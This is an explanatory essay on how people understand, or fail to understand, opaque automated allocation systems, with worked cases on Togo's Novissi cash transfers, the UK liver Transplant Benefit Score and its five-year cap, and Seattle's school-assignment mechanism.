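# Human understanding of opaque automated allocation systems and the risk of dependence

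## What is an automated allocation system, and what does it take to understand one?

An automated allocation system is software that decides who receives a scarce good, service or payment, or that ranks people so that an official can decide. Hospitals use such systems to offer donor livers, education authorities use them to assign school places, and welfare agencies use them to decide who gets cash or how many hours of home care a person receives. Applicants who lose out generally want to know why, and the officials who answer for the result ought to know too. A system is opaque when the people it affects, or the people responsible for it, cannot tell why it produces its results.

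### Three kinds of system

The simplest kind of automated allocation system is a fixed formula that adds up points for a short list of facts about each applicant. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes one from Togo, a scorecard of ten questions about a household on topics such as its region, its members' schooling, what it owns and its sugar consumption. The scorecard uses the answers to estimate the chance that the household is poor.

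A matching procedure assigns places by combining applicants' ranked choices with the priorities that institutions give them. Many school systems use one that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Each child applies to the first school on the family's list. Each school provisionally keeps the children with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest, who apply to the next school on their lists. Places become final only when a round passes without a rejection. Because a later applicant with higher priority can still displace a child held provisionally, a family loses nothing by listing its real favourite first. Economists call such a procedure strategyproof, meaning that no applicant can gain by misreporting preferences.

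The remaining kind ranks people by a statistical prediction. The UK's score for offering donor livers relies on predictions of survival, and Togo's Novissi programme relied on predictions of poverty. Togo launched Novissi in April 2020 to send money by mobile phone to people who had lost work because of lockdowns. The government had no register of household incomes, so at first it paid people around the capital, Lomé, whose voter roll entries listed an informal occupation. Later that year it wanted to reach the rural poor, but the roll had little information about them.

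Aiken and her co-authors helped to build the rural version, which worked in two steps. Estimates of wealth from satellite images, one for every square of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, identified the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. The researchers then surveyed phone subscribers, matched the answers to the phone companies' records of how each person used the phone, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. The model gave each subscriber a score, and the money stretched to the poorest 29% by that score. In a test against the survey, the method found 47% of the people it was meant to find. Paying everyone in the poorest cantons until the money ran out would have found 33%, and a lottery about 30%. So the model did better than the realistic alternatives and still missed more than half of its target. (The survey's own measure of poverty was itself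 an estimate, from questions about assets and the like, because nobody could collect full spending data by phone during the pandemic.)

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, sorts these systems another way, by where the rule comes from. People may write a rule for software to apply, software may imitate people's past judgements, or it may derive a rule from data. The origin matters for understanding because somebody chose each weight in a points formula and can defend it. In Novissi's phone model, the researchers chose what to predict and which data to use, and the weights followed from those choices.

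### Four things a person may understand

Suppose a housing office has two empty flats and five applicants. Its formula gives two points for each full year on the waiting list, five for each child and eight for a certified medical need. The two applicants with the most points get the flats, and the longer wait breaks a tie.

| Applicant | Years waiting | Children | Medical need | Points | Result |
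|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 9 | 0 | no | 18 | flat |
| Daniel | 6 | 1 | no | 17 | flat |
| Eve | 1 | 1 | yes | 15 | none |
| Carla | 3 | 0 | yes | 14 | none |
| Boris | 2 | 2 | no | 14 | none |

Anyone who can add can check these totals, and so understands the system's mechanics, which are the steps that turn its inputs into an allocation.

Its properties are harder to see. These are general facts about how a system behaves, such as whom it favours or whether an honest answer can hurt an applicant. In this formula a medical need counts for as much as four years of waiting, so between two applicants with the same number of children, the healthy one ranks higher if he registered more than four years before the sick one. With the same weights, illness nearly always comes first on a list where most people wait two or three years, but often does not on a list where waits run to fifteen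 years. Similarly, when Aiken and her co-authors used a model or phone records about 18 months out of date in Togo, the precision of the predictions fell by 10 to 14%, a loss nearly as large as the method's whole gain over choosing people by area.

Eve wants her case reason, meaning the factors that decided her result and what would have changed it. She finished two points behind Daniel. Registering one year earlier would have tied her with him, and he would have won the tie-break. She would have come first if she had registered two years earlier.

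Independent judgement is the ability to assess Eve's case, or to share out the two flats, without the system's output. Suppose her medical certificate is for her son's asthma and the walls of her present home are black with mould. The formula has no field for mould, but a caseworker who has visited might well put her ahead of Daniel. A colleague who knows only the formula can confirm that 15 is the correct total but has no basis for saying whether it is sensible.

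With Novissi, even the reason for a particular person's outcome could be hard to find, because it might have nothing to do with the model. Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried to register for the rural payments, 72% succeeded, after four attempts on average. About 27% of registrations then matched no phone record, probably because people had bought new SIM cards or registered ones they rarely used. A villager who got nothing might have failed to get through the phone menu, changed SIM cards, or received too high a wealth estimate, and a full account of the model would have helped explain only the last of these.

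People in different positions need different parts of this. A recipient mostly needs the case reason, since it can expose a wrong entry in the file or point to something worth changing. She also needs to know a few properties, above all whether telling the truth or taking a job will count against her, because people act on what they believe about a rule. In Indonesia, for example, an article on Devpolicy reports that formal employment fell by around 8%, relative to its average, in the first year after the later rounds of cash transfers, which ranked households partly by occupation and employment status. The article's likely explanation is that people near the threshold feared a formal job would lose them future help, though they may not have known exactly how the ranking worked. It says little is known about whether a more opaque ranking would increase or reduce such caution.

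A caseworker needs case reasons, so that she can explain and correct results, and independent judgement, without which there is little point in her reviewing the case. A manager needs to know the properties, and needs someone on the staff who knows the mechanics well enough to check that the software applies the actual policy. The textbook chapter describes how software comes to differ from policy when programmers make mistakes or decide for themselves what a vague policy means. The manager should also know whether the staff could still allocate the flats if the software failed. A legislator doesn't need to know the code, but she should not vote for "eight points for medical need" without knowing that it means four years in the queue. In a predictive system, she should also know what the model predicts, because choosing what to predict is a policy decision.

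### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Jenna Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or agency withholds the rule to protect its business or to stop people from gaming it. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, since most people cannot read code even when it is public. The third is the scale and complexity of the method, which can prevent even an expert with full access from understanding it.

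Each calls for a different remedy. If the housing office keeps its weights secret, publishing them solves most of the problem. Publishing the code of a school-matching procedure does little for parents, who need somebody to explain it. If Novissi's phone model had been published, a farmer would have learned almost nothing from it, and a statistician would not have learned much about why that farmer was not selected just by reading it.

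A simple allocation system can be more accurate than a complex one, although complexity had some benefit in rural Togo. Aiken and her co-authors also tested a rule there that anyone could follow, paying the people who spent least on calls and texts. It identified 32% of the poorest, barely better than the lottery. But when they simulated a nationwide programme using a survey conducted in people's homes, the ten-question scorecard identified 60% of the poorest and the phone model 50%. Devpolicy cites a similar result from Bangladesh, where machine learning identified 32% of the poorest households from phone data and 52% from household characteristics. The phone model's advantage in Togo was that it didn't need a household register, which the country lacked. Where a government can afford to ask people ten questions, the simpler system may also be more accurate, although phone data remain cheaper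 for screening very large numbers of people.

Reliance can also erode people's existing understanding. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of error warrants, usually because the system has been reliable. Psychologists have studied this complacency mainly in people who monitor machines. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the system raised no alert. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that officials may also follow the computer's recommendation to minimise their own responsibility. Skill erosion is the decline of a person's or an organisation's ability to do a task that automation has taken over. Dependence is reliance on a system that nobody can any longer correct, replace or suspend without unacceptable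 expense or disruption.

### Human allocators are hard to understand too

An official who explains why one family got a flat and another did not may be lying, or may be sincere and still wrong. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from psychological research showing that people often do not know why they chose as they did and make up their reasons afterwards. To learn how people decide, researchers therefore have to run experiments rather than rely on their explanations. The business school Chicago Booth recounts one in which fictitious applicants with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with African American-sounding names, a gap that interviews with the recruiters would probably not have revealed.

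Kleinberg and his co-authors accept that nobody can tell what a complex algorithm will do by reading its code, and that it has to be run. But an investigator can run it as often as they like, changing a single fact about an applicant to see whether the result changes. They can also look up which data went into it and which outcome its builders chose for it to predict. If women do worse than men under some screening rule, the investigator can therefore try to work out whether the gap comes from the rule, the data, the chosen outcome or a difference that existed beforehand. Where officials make the final decision, the records can show each override, meaning each decision that departs from the system's recommendation.

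All this depends on someone keeping the data and the model and giving investigators access to them. Kleinberg and his co-authors make the same point, and warn that without rules requiring this, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Running the system repeatedly reveals its properties, but doesn't give anyone independent judgement. It can also supply a case reason to whoever has access, who is rarely the applicant. Records are useful for studying human decisions too. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure unjustified differences between groups in both kinds of decision.

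In the philosophical version of the argument, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators will apply a double standard, demanding more transparency from software than human deciders have ever offered. A judge or a loan officer gives a few sentences of reasons, and nobody asks what went on in their brain. The public may make the same mistake. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports the view of Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that people ask less of human deciders because they wrongly believe they understand them.

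Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque systems are at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if so, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise looks weaker, because two deciders can be equally opaque and both fall short of what an applicant is owed. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends the double standard itself for certain kinds of situation.

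The textbook chapter contains what I think is the most damaging objection to the comparison as Zerilli and his co-authors draw it, but the objection needs to be stated carefully.

Allocation software usually replaces an office rather than a single official. Offices have written rules, files, supervisors and a route of appeal because the reasoning of individual officials is hard to inspect. An agency that replaces the office with a model, and defends the model by saying that people are opaque too, has removed the safeguards that made the officials' opacity tolerable. The comparison needs care because offices often fail by this standard. The chapter acknowledges that bureaucracies can be as capricious as individuals, and more dehumanising.

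Scale also matters, because every office uses the same formula. Five caseworkers with discretion might judge the mould on Eve's walls differently, and at a second interview she might meet one who thinks it important. Under the formula, she has 15 points in every office. According to *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the most prominent objection to using one algorithm for all decisions of a type is that the same people may be shut out everywhere.

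Accuracy can also suffer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when several deciders adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one of them alone. In the model in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), a common evaluator tends to select applicants whom the deciders like less, but it also gets more applicants their first choice. These models mostly concern applicants who can try several employers or colleges. A town usually has only one housing office, with or without software, so automation there removes variety among caseworkers rather than among offices. That variety was also a source of complaints, because two identical families could get different answers.

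*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) quantifies the effect of such variety. It models two groups whose average risk differs by Δ, a score that tracks true risk with fidelity ρ (from 0 to 1), and a cut-off t that rises as the service gets scarcer. The ratio between the groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to exp(t·ρ·Δ). With average risks of 0.5 and 0 and a cut-off of 2, members of the higher-risk group are about 1.6 times as likely to get the service when ρ is 0.4, and 2.9 times as likely when ρ is 1. When the service is less scarce and the cut-off is 0.5, the same improvement in the score raises the ratio only from 1.2 to 1.6. A precise ranking therefore takes away some of the chance that imprecise judgement leaves the lower-risk group.

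The same pattern appears in Toronto child-welfare files and American breast-cancer records, but these tests added random noise to existing scores, so they don't show that real caseworkers' errors are similarly unbiased. A wider gap is also not always unjust. In the cancer data, precision benefited Black patients, who had a higher predicted risk of death.

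## Why did patients and doctors fail to see what the UK liver allocation score was doing?

Until March 2018, a British patient's chance of a donated liver depended partly on geography. Each liver went to a transplant centre according to the zone the donor came from, and the centre then offered it to its own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A short formula, the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), estimated need from a few blood measurements.

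NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ donation, replaced this with the National Liver Offering Scheme, in which software ranks patients across the country. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme* states that the aim was to place each liver with the patient most likely to benefit. NHSBT expected this to increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

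Younger patients fell further behind older ones under the scheme, though anyone reading that description would expect it to help the young, who have the most years to gain. People with liver cancer also rarely got a liver through the score in its first three years, because its formulas, all of which a statistician could have read, gave a patient with a tumour a longer predicted survival than the same patient without one.

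### From blood test to offer

The Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients. It uses 21 facts about the recipient, including age and the type and severity of disease, and seven about the donor, according to *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to the Lancet by Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023).

When a liver becomes available, the software predicts how long each eligible adult on the list would live without a transplant (called "need") and how long they would live with this particular liver (called "utility"). Both predictions count only the next five years. The score is utility minus need, in days. NHSBT offers the liver to the patient with the highest score and, if that patient's doctors decline, to the patient with the next highest score.

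Each prediction comes from a regression model, a formula statisticians fitted to past patients' records. It starts from a baseline curve, which gives the share of typical patients still alive after any number of days. The patient's own details, each multiplied by a fixed weight, then raise or lower the curve. The area under the adjusted curve over the first five years is the number of days the patient can expect to live in that period.

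The charity British Liver Trust explains in its guide for patients that a patient's score changes with every liver because the calculation includes the donor's details. So nobody on the list has a fixed place in a queue that a doctor could look up and report.

The score also governs only some of the livers, those from donors who died after their brain stopped functioning. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, and the doctors there choose who gets it. Children and the most urgent cases have their own routes. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) also picks about a tenth of the livers that reach the non-urgent adult list at random and directs them to people with less common conditions, whom it ranks mainly by waiting time. In the 90 months to September 2025, surgeons carried out 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors, according to NHSBT's *National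 Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. About 2,400 of these used a liver that a centre had accepted for a named patient with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, the group that the score ranks. So a patient who wants to know why she is still waiting must first find out which route applies to her.

### The five-year cap

Transplants can add decades to a life, but the score counts only five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the developers chose that period because they had data for it but not for longer ones. The example below shows the effect on two invented patients, with all figures in years of expected life.

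| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Next five years, without a transplant | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Next five years, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| **Gain that the score counts** | **1.0** | **2.9** |
| Whole life, without a transplant | 8 | 2 |
| Whole life, with a transplant | 35 | 16 |
| **Gain over a lifetime** | **27** | **14** |

The man's score is much higher, so he gets the liver, although the woman would gain almost twice as many years from it. Even if she were certain to survive all five years after surgery, her score would rise only to 1.5. To overtake him, she would have to deteriorate until her expected survival without a transplant fell below 1.6 years, which is roughly the same as his.

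The cap also has a less obvious effect. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival under the cap is around 4.5 years for most groups. Subtracting each patient's need from a number that hardly varies gives nearly the same order as ranking patients by need alone. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mostly assesses need, even though its supporters had presented the modelling of survival after transplant as the main reason for adopting it.

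The same pattern appears in real patient records. A 2024 modelling study by members of the group behind the Lancet letter used data on 1,808 people assessed by the Edinburgh transplant unit since 2002, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 25 to 49 and those aged 60 or over were equally ill by the older UKELD measure, with a median score of 56 in both groups, but the median benefit score was 706 days for the younger group and 1,317 days for the older group.

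| Median prediction, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions with a transplant differ by 26 days and those without one by 598, so nearly the whole gap comes from the estimate of need. This matters for what kind of mistake, if any, the scheme makes. If younger people really do survive three times as long with equally bad blood results, the need predictions are right, and the dispute is over whether a liver should go to the person in most immediate danger or the one with most life to gain. If they don't, the score is wrong by its own standard too. The study warned that biases in the waiting-list data could make the predictions inaccurate. (People leave those data when they receive a transplant, so nobody can observe how long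 they would have lived without it.)

The score could put younger patients at a severe disadvantage. In the model, some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, could score high enough to be likely to get an offer. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which marks highly urgent disease, to do the same. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said in the Financial Times that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill. That goes further than the modelling, which supports a very high bar for younger patients but not quite an impossible one.

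Younger patients were already waiting longer than older patients when the scheme began. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 could expect to wait 172 days, about 40 days longer than people over 60. The difference had since grown to 156 days.

### How a tumour came to lengthen predicted survival

Liver cancer typically develops in a liver already damaged by chronic disease, so a tumour should add to the patient's existing risk of early death. To test whether the score reflected this, Attia and colleagues took simulated patients who had only chronic liver disease, gave each one a tumour, and recalculated the score.

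A tumour diagnosis usually raised a patient's predicted survival without a transplant. In the median case, a small tumour multiplied it by 2.08, multiple tumours by 2.07 and a large tumour by 1.49. The effect varied widely. For a quarter of patients a small tumour multiplied predicted survival by five or more, and for a quarter a large tumour left it unchanged or shortened it. Patients expected to live longer without a transplant have less need of one, so a longer predicted survival lowered their score and made an offer less likely.

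The letter took its figures on real patients from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Thirty-Six Month Review* (2021). Patients with cancer were 1.58 times as likely as those with chronic disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). Some of this excess may come from longer waits, since patients the score passes over spend more time at risk. The ratio is therefore evidence of harm, but it doesn't measure how far off the predictions were.

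The scheme used one set of regression models for patients with cancer and another for patients without, each built on a different source of data. Here are two invented formulas, much simpler than the real ones, for the number of days a patient will live without a transplant:

- without cancer: 1,500 − 30 × severity
- with cancer: 1,600 − 20 × severity − 50 × width of the tumour in centimetres

Both formulas look sensible. Each predicts that sicker patients die sooner, and the second also predicts that a bigger tumour shortens life. For a patient with a severity of 30 and no cancer, the first formula predicts 600 days of life without a transplant. If she develops a tumour two centimetres wide, she moves to the second formula, which predicts 900. If she would live 1,600 days with a transplant in either case, having cancer lowers her score from 1,000 to 700.

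Every weight in both formulas has the right sign, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will not find the fault. It appears only when someone scores the same patient with both formulas. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this may be why it went undetected for so long.

The liver score can be compared with an older medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to develop complications. That pattern was real, but it existed only because hospitals sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Researchers noticed this before anyone used the model, and the case became a standard argument for models that people can read. The liver score used readable models and still went wrong, which suggests that reading the parts of a system does not replace running the whole system on test patients.

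The Lancet published replies from other clinicians. According to a reader's summary under the article by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and co-authors answered that young people with cancer have more stable livers, and that they do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. The first point could explain why the data looked as they did, and the average prediction for cancer patients may have been about right. But that prediction would still be wrong for someone with a failing liver who then develops a tumour, because the tumour does not stabilise the liver. The second point, if true, is a reason to predict shorter survival after a transplant, but the anomaly was in the prediction of survival without one.

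### Who knew, and when

A patient group saw the age problem in 2015, three years before the launch. It warned through official channels that the five-year cap "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It added that a younger person who dies loses more years of life, and that young adults would have to compete directly with all other adults, whereas children and small adults already had national priority for small livers. To work this out, the group needed only the definition of what the score would predict, not the regression weights.

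Yet the cap stayed, at the launch and in the 2022 revision. Narayanan and colleagues say it is unclear why, and that the developers may not have realised how strong the effect was. A 2024 paper on the algorithm still discussed the cap among its limitations but did not mention the cap's effect on younger patients.

Few others noticed, probably in part because public explanations concentrated on the inputs. A patient who finds her age on the list of 28 factors can't tell whether being young will help or hurt her, even though the list looks like full disclosure. Even careful explanations can be unclear about what the score measures. The British Liver Trust's guide describes it as the difference between a person's chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. Someone who dies four years and eleven months after the operation gains nothing from it on that measure, but gets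 credit for almost the full five years on a measure in days.

In 2018, the charity PSC Support told people already on the waiting list that they were due to get a letter about the new scheme, in a notice titled *National Liver Offering Scheme Introduced*. Sarah Meredith joined the list in July 2021. She needed a liver because of a rare complication of cystic fibrosis, and had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital. When the BBC interviewed her in 2023, she was 31 and had waited two years without a call.

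The Financial Times reported that a liver patient found out by accident that a score existed and would decide her case. Her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it. When she asked the NHS to explain the score, it told her more than once that she wouldn't understand. She also learned that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal.

Meredith finally got help from a public web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had co-written the Lancet letter, and his team. It works out the score from a patient's details, so anyone can enter a case, change the age, and see how the score changes. Meredith used it and saw how heavily her age counted against her, without learning any of the statistics behind the score. Narayanan and colleagues take this as proof that the inscrutability of such algorithms is a myth, at least for a patient who cares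 about one case.

That seems right about the score's behaviour. A calculator can show that a 30-year-old scores lower than a 62-year-old with the same blood results, but it can't show whether the predictions behind the scores are accurate, or how a patient compares with everyone else on the list that night. This calculator existed because specialists outside the allocation service took the trouble to build it.

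Her doctors' ignorance is harder to explain than hers, since they worked with the scheme's offers. Part of the reason may be that each of them saw little of the ranking. Under the old system, each centre chose between its own patients. After 2018 that choice moved to NHSBT's operations hub, and the centre received only an offer for a named person. Among patients who received any named offers in the scheme's first 90 months, the median number was two, far too few for a doctor to infer how the score weighs age.

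NHSBT did have data for the whole country, and its monitoring worked in some respects. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change into the liver software, which altered how many patients appeared as named candidates. NHSBT removed the change after eight days. It took longer to address the disadvantage to cancer patients, but it revised the score's estimates on 4 October 2022, five months before the Lancet printed the letter that explained the anomaly to a wider audience. In May 2023, after committee discussions, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models, although the factor was statistically significant.

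The disadvantage to cancer patients had shown up in deaths and removals from the list, which NHSBT already tracked. Long waits among younger patients were less likely to show up in those figures. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that his younger patients are not going to die immediately but visibly deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely, and that some of them do die. If monitoring relies mainly on deaths, a group harmed mostly by waiting can be disadvantaged for years before anyone has to explain it.

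### What the scheme achieved

The developers tested the score before adopting it. Allen and colleagues describe building one model of survival on the list and another of survival after a transplant, then replaying past allocations on a separate group of patients whose data had not been used to build either model. They counted deaths on the list and years of life under three rules, using the first model alone, the second alone and the two combined, and the combined score performed best.

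After the launch, mortality on the waiting list fell significantly (p<0.0001), and patients lived longer from the day they joined it (p=0.005). Survival after transplant did not worsen. According to the 2024 modelling study, death rates on the list also evened out across ages as livers moved from younger patients to older ones. Someone who thinks the patient closest to death should come first could fairly call these results a success.

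But the scheme introduced the new score at the same time as it began pooling livers nationally, which meant a very sick patient in Leeds could now receive a liver that would once have stayed in London. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the pooling, or a better estimate of need, produced the gains. Comparing the years before and after 2018 cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of pooling. The simulations are better evidence for the score, though they too rest on predictions over a limited period.

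Longer follow-up gives a less favourable picture of the scheme. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, 10 to 11% of adult non-urgent patients who joined the list in the years before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12%. The two-year figure was 12 to 14% before the scheme and has been 9 to 14% since. The scheme's worst years therefore look no better than the old system, although the pandemic disrupted transplants everywhere during this period. Survival one year after a transplant has shown no significant change.

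Returning to the old regional system would bring back its faults. Under that system, a patient's prospects depended on the supply of livers in the local zone and on how one centre's doctors prioritised their own patients. The old system was also statistical, as the reader who summarised the Lancet replies pointed out, because UKELD is itself a formula for predicting severity. According to the same reader, Qu and Schmelzle warned in their reply that MELD, the severity score the critics preferred, has its own problems with cancer patients. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that adjusting the algorithm in favour of one group would inevitably disadvantage another.

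The British Liver Trust's guide tells patients that a liver scheme can give priority to the sickest (need), to those who will live longest with the organ (utility), or to those who gain most from it (benefit), and that the UK chose benefit. But when Olive McGowan, NHSBT's chief nurse, defended the scheme to the BBC, she said its task was to prevent deaths on the waiting list and to transplant those most in need. Her account fits what the score does better than the official one. I suspect this mismatch misled people more than the complexity of the regression did, because patients who had been told "benefit" had no reason to check whether the scheme was delivering something else.

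### The review of 2025

NHSBT set up a formal review, and seven patient organisations responded jointly in April 2025. In their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they accepted that fewer people were dying on the list. They asked for an independent check of the algorithm and a clear explanation of how much weight each factor carries. They also asked NHSBT to consider giving more weight to years gained beyond the five-year cap, now that more data existed, and to say whether the correction it had made for cancer patients two and a half years earlier had worked.

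Their other main request was for the score to account for quality of life. Patients described years of exhaustion, lost careers and, in some cases, suicidal thoughts while they waited. A measure of survival gives no weight to any of this unless it also shortens life.

NHSBT presented draft recommendations to patients and charities on 23 September 2025. PSC Support, which represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors typically diagnose in a person's twenties or thirties, published its reply six days later. As PSC Support's *NLOS* sets them out, the recommendations include:

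- a score based on need, with quality of life and further clinical measures added to UKELD
- an end to the use of age as an unadjusted factor
- a tool with which patients and doctors can calculate priority scores
- an appeals process, to start immediately.

These proposals would do more than repair the existing score. If NHSBT had kept benefit as the aim and lifted the cap, the 30-year-old in the invented example would have moved well ahead of the 62-year-old. A need-based score that ignored age would treat two people with the same blood results alike, whatever each stood to gain over a lifetime. Narayanan and colleagues dislike removing age from such formulas, because dropping a sensitive input often fails to remove a bias, but they concede that doing so may be easier to defend to the public. Basing the score on need would also bring the scheme's official aim closer to what the score has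 mostly measured since 2018.

PSC Support backed the changes but doubted that they would come quickly. It cited the review's finding that adjustments NHSBT's advisers had agreed to were still not in place after more than five years, and it called for computer systems that could keep up with such changes. Until a new scheme has been shown to work, the charity wants centres to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. This is the one part of the system where doctors have had some freedom to help patients disadvantaged by the score.

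In November 2025, NHSBT's statisticians were working out the likely effects of the recommendations (NHS Blood and Transplant, *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, 2025). A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Lisa Mumford, who heads NHSBT's transplant statistics, and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Lancet letter, would lead its implementation. No decision on a replacement score appears to have become public in 2026.

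## How do institutions lose track of the rules their own systems apply?

Unlike the statisticians behind the UK's liver score, who could say which formula their software used, school officials in Seattle could not agree on theirs. In *Minimalist Market Design* (2023), the economist Tayfun Sönmez describes how Chris MacGregor, a software engineer whose son was about to start kindergarten, tried in early 2007 to find out how to rank schools on the district's selection form. Some people warned him that putting a school first would waste his first choice if his son was unlikely to get in, while a few said it made no difference. Each answer described a procedure the district had used, but it had dropped one of them eight years earlier.

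### Why the order of a list can matter

The warning makes sense under the Boston mechanism, which Boston's schools used until a reform in 2005. Each child first applies to the family's first choice. Schools accept applicants in order of priority until they run out of places, and every acceptance is final. Rejected children then apply to their second choices, which may already be full, and so on down the list.

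In 1999 Seattle switched to deferred acceptance, Gale and Shapley's procedure in which schools hold places provisionally until the last round.

Suppose three schools, Hill, Lake and Park, have one place each. Hill gives priority to George, then Farah, then Hana. Lake gives priority to Farah, then Hana, then George. All three children like Park least.

| Pupil | Real preferences | Boston, honest lists | Boston, Farah lists Lake first | Deferred acceptance, honest lists |
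|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | Hill, Lake, Park | Park | Lake | Lake |
| George | Hill, Lake, Park | Hill | Hill | Hill |
| Hana | Lake, Hill, Park | Lake | Park | Park |

Under the Boston mechanism, when students list schools in their true order of preference, George and Farah both apply to Hill first. Hill admits George, and Hana gets the place at Lake. Farah then applies to Lake, where she has the highest priority, but Hana's place is already final, so Farah ends up at Park. She would have got Lake if she had listed it first.

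Under deferred acceptance, Hana's place at Lake is only provisional. After Hill rejects Farah, she applies to Lake and displaces Hana because she has higher priority there. Hana then applies to Hill, which rejects her, and she goes to Park. Farah gets Lake, so listing Hill first did not hurt her.

Cautious advice can harm students under deferred acceptance. If George moves away and Farah and Hana list schools in their true order of preference, Farah gets Hill and Hana gets Lake, as each wanted. But if Farah has listed Lake first to be safe, she gets Lake and Hana ends up at Hill.

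The Boston mechanism has an advantage too. With honest lists, it gave two of the three children their first choice, while deferred acceptance gave only one. Mennle and Seuken (2014), in *Trade-offs in School Choice*, prove that when everyone is honest and the two procedures can be ranked by how many pupils get their higher choices, the Boston mechanism ranks higher. Their simulations with preferences from Mexico City's high school admissions also favored it. But the Boston mechanism gives families like Farah's a reason not to be honest, and it can leave honest families worse off. Sönmez reports that in Boston, 27% of the children whose families put two consistently oversubscribed schools at the top of their lists were left unassigned. A district could reasonably choose either procedure, but families need to know which one it uses.

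### Seattle's poorly explained reform

The 1999 change, the Barnhart–Waldman amendment, was named after two school board members who knew that American hospitals used deferred acceptance to fill entry-level medical jobs. The district explained the change poorly, if at all, and specialists missed it too. Sönmez, who was studying school assignment then, thought Seattle still used the Boston mechanism, partly because he had read a local newspaper's warning to parents about listing schools where their children had low priority.

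In 2001, during a court challenge to the assignment plan, a lawyer asked the school board's president to explain the amendment. The president began, "If I could I'd be the first", then said that children who missed their first choice now had their second choices considered together with everyone else's second choices, and ended by asking whether the answer was "clear as mud". Read literally, the explanation describes the Boston mechanism. Under deferred acceptance, those children also compete with children who listed the same school first and hold places there provisionally, as Farah competes with Hana for Lake.

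Yet the president also said, correctly, that families could now list their real preferences. So the president knew the fact about the system that mattered most to parents but not why it was true, and would have struggled to convince a principal who doubted it.

MacGregor settled the question by reading the source code, which the district let him see after three weeks of negotiation. It ran deferred acceptance, so the few officials who had told him not to bother with strategy were right. Nobody appears to have counted the families who had by then given up a better place by listing a safer school first. Some would probably have done so even without bad advice, since many participants in a laboratory experiment by Sönmez and Yan Chen misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance when nobody told them that honesty was safe.

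In June 2009 the board proposed going back to the Boston mechanism, and the city did so from the 2011–12 school year. The district said its new plan was partly meant to cut transport costs. Sönmez and his colleague Parag Pathak wrote to committee members, and the only plausible explanation they found for the reversal was that deferred acceptance let parents try for a distant school without risking their place at the nearest one. Opponents feared, among other things, that families would keep listing schools honestly because that had been the right advice under the old rule.

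Sönmez raises the possibility that the district deliberately kept the procedure obscure to discourage travel. The later concern about transport fits that theory. But the president said in the deposition that families could list their real choices, which would be an odd thing to disclose if the district were hiding how the procedure worked. Confusion explains the evidence at least as well as deliberate secrecy does.

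### Arkansas and the missing diagnoses

Seattle's software did what the amendment required. In Arkansas the software itself contained errors, and they came to light only through a lawsuit.

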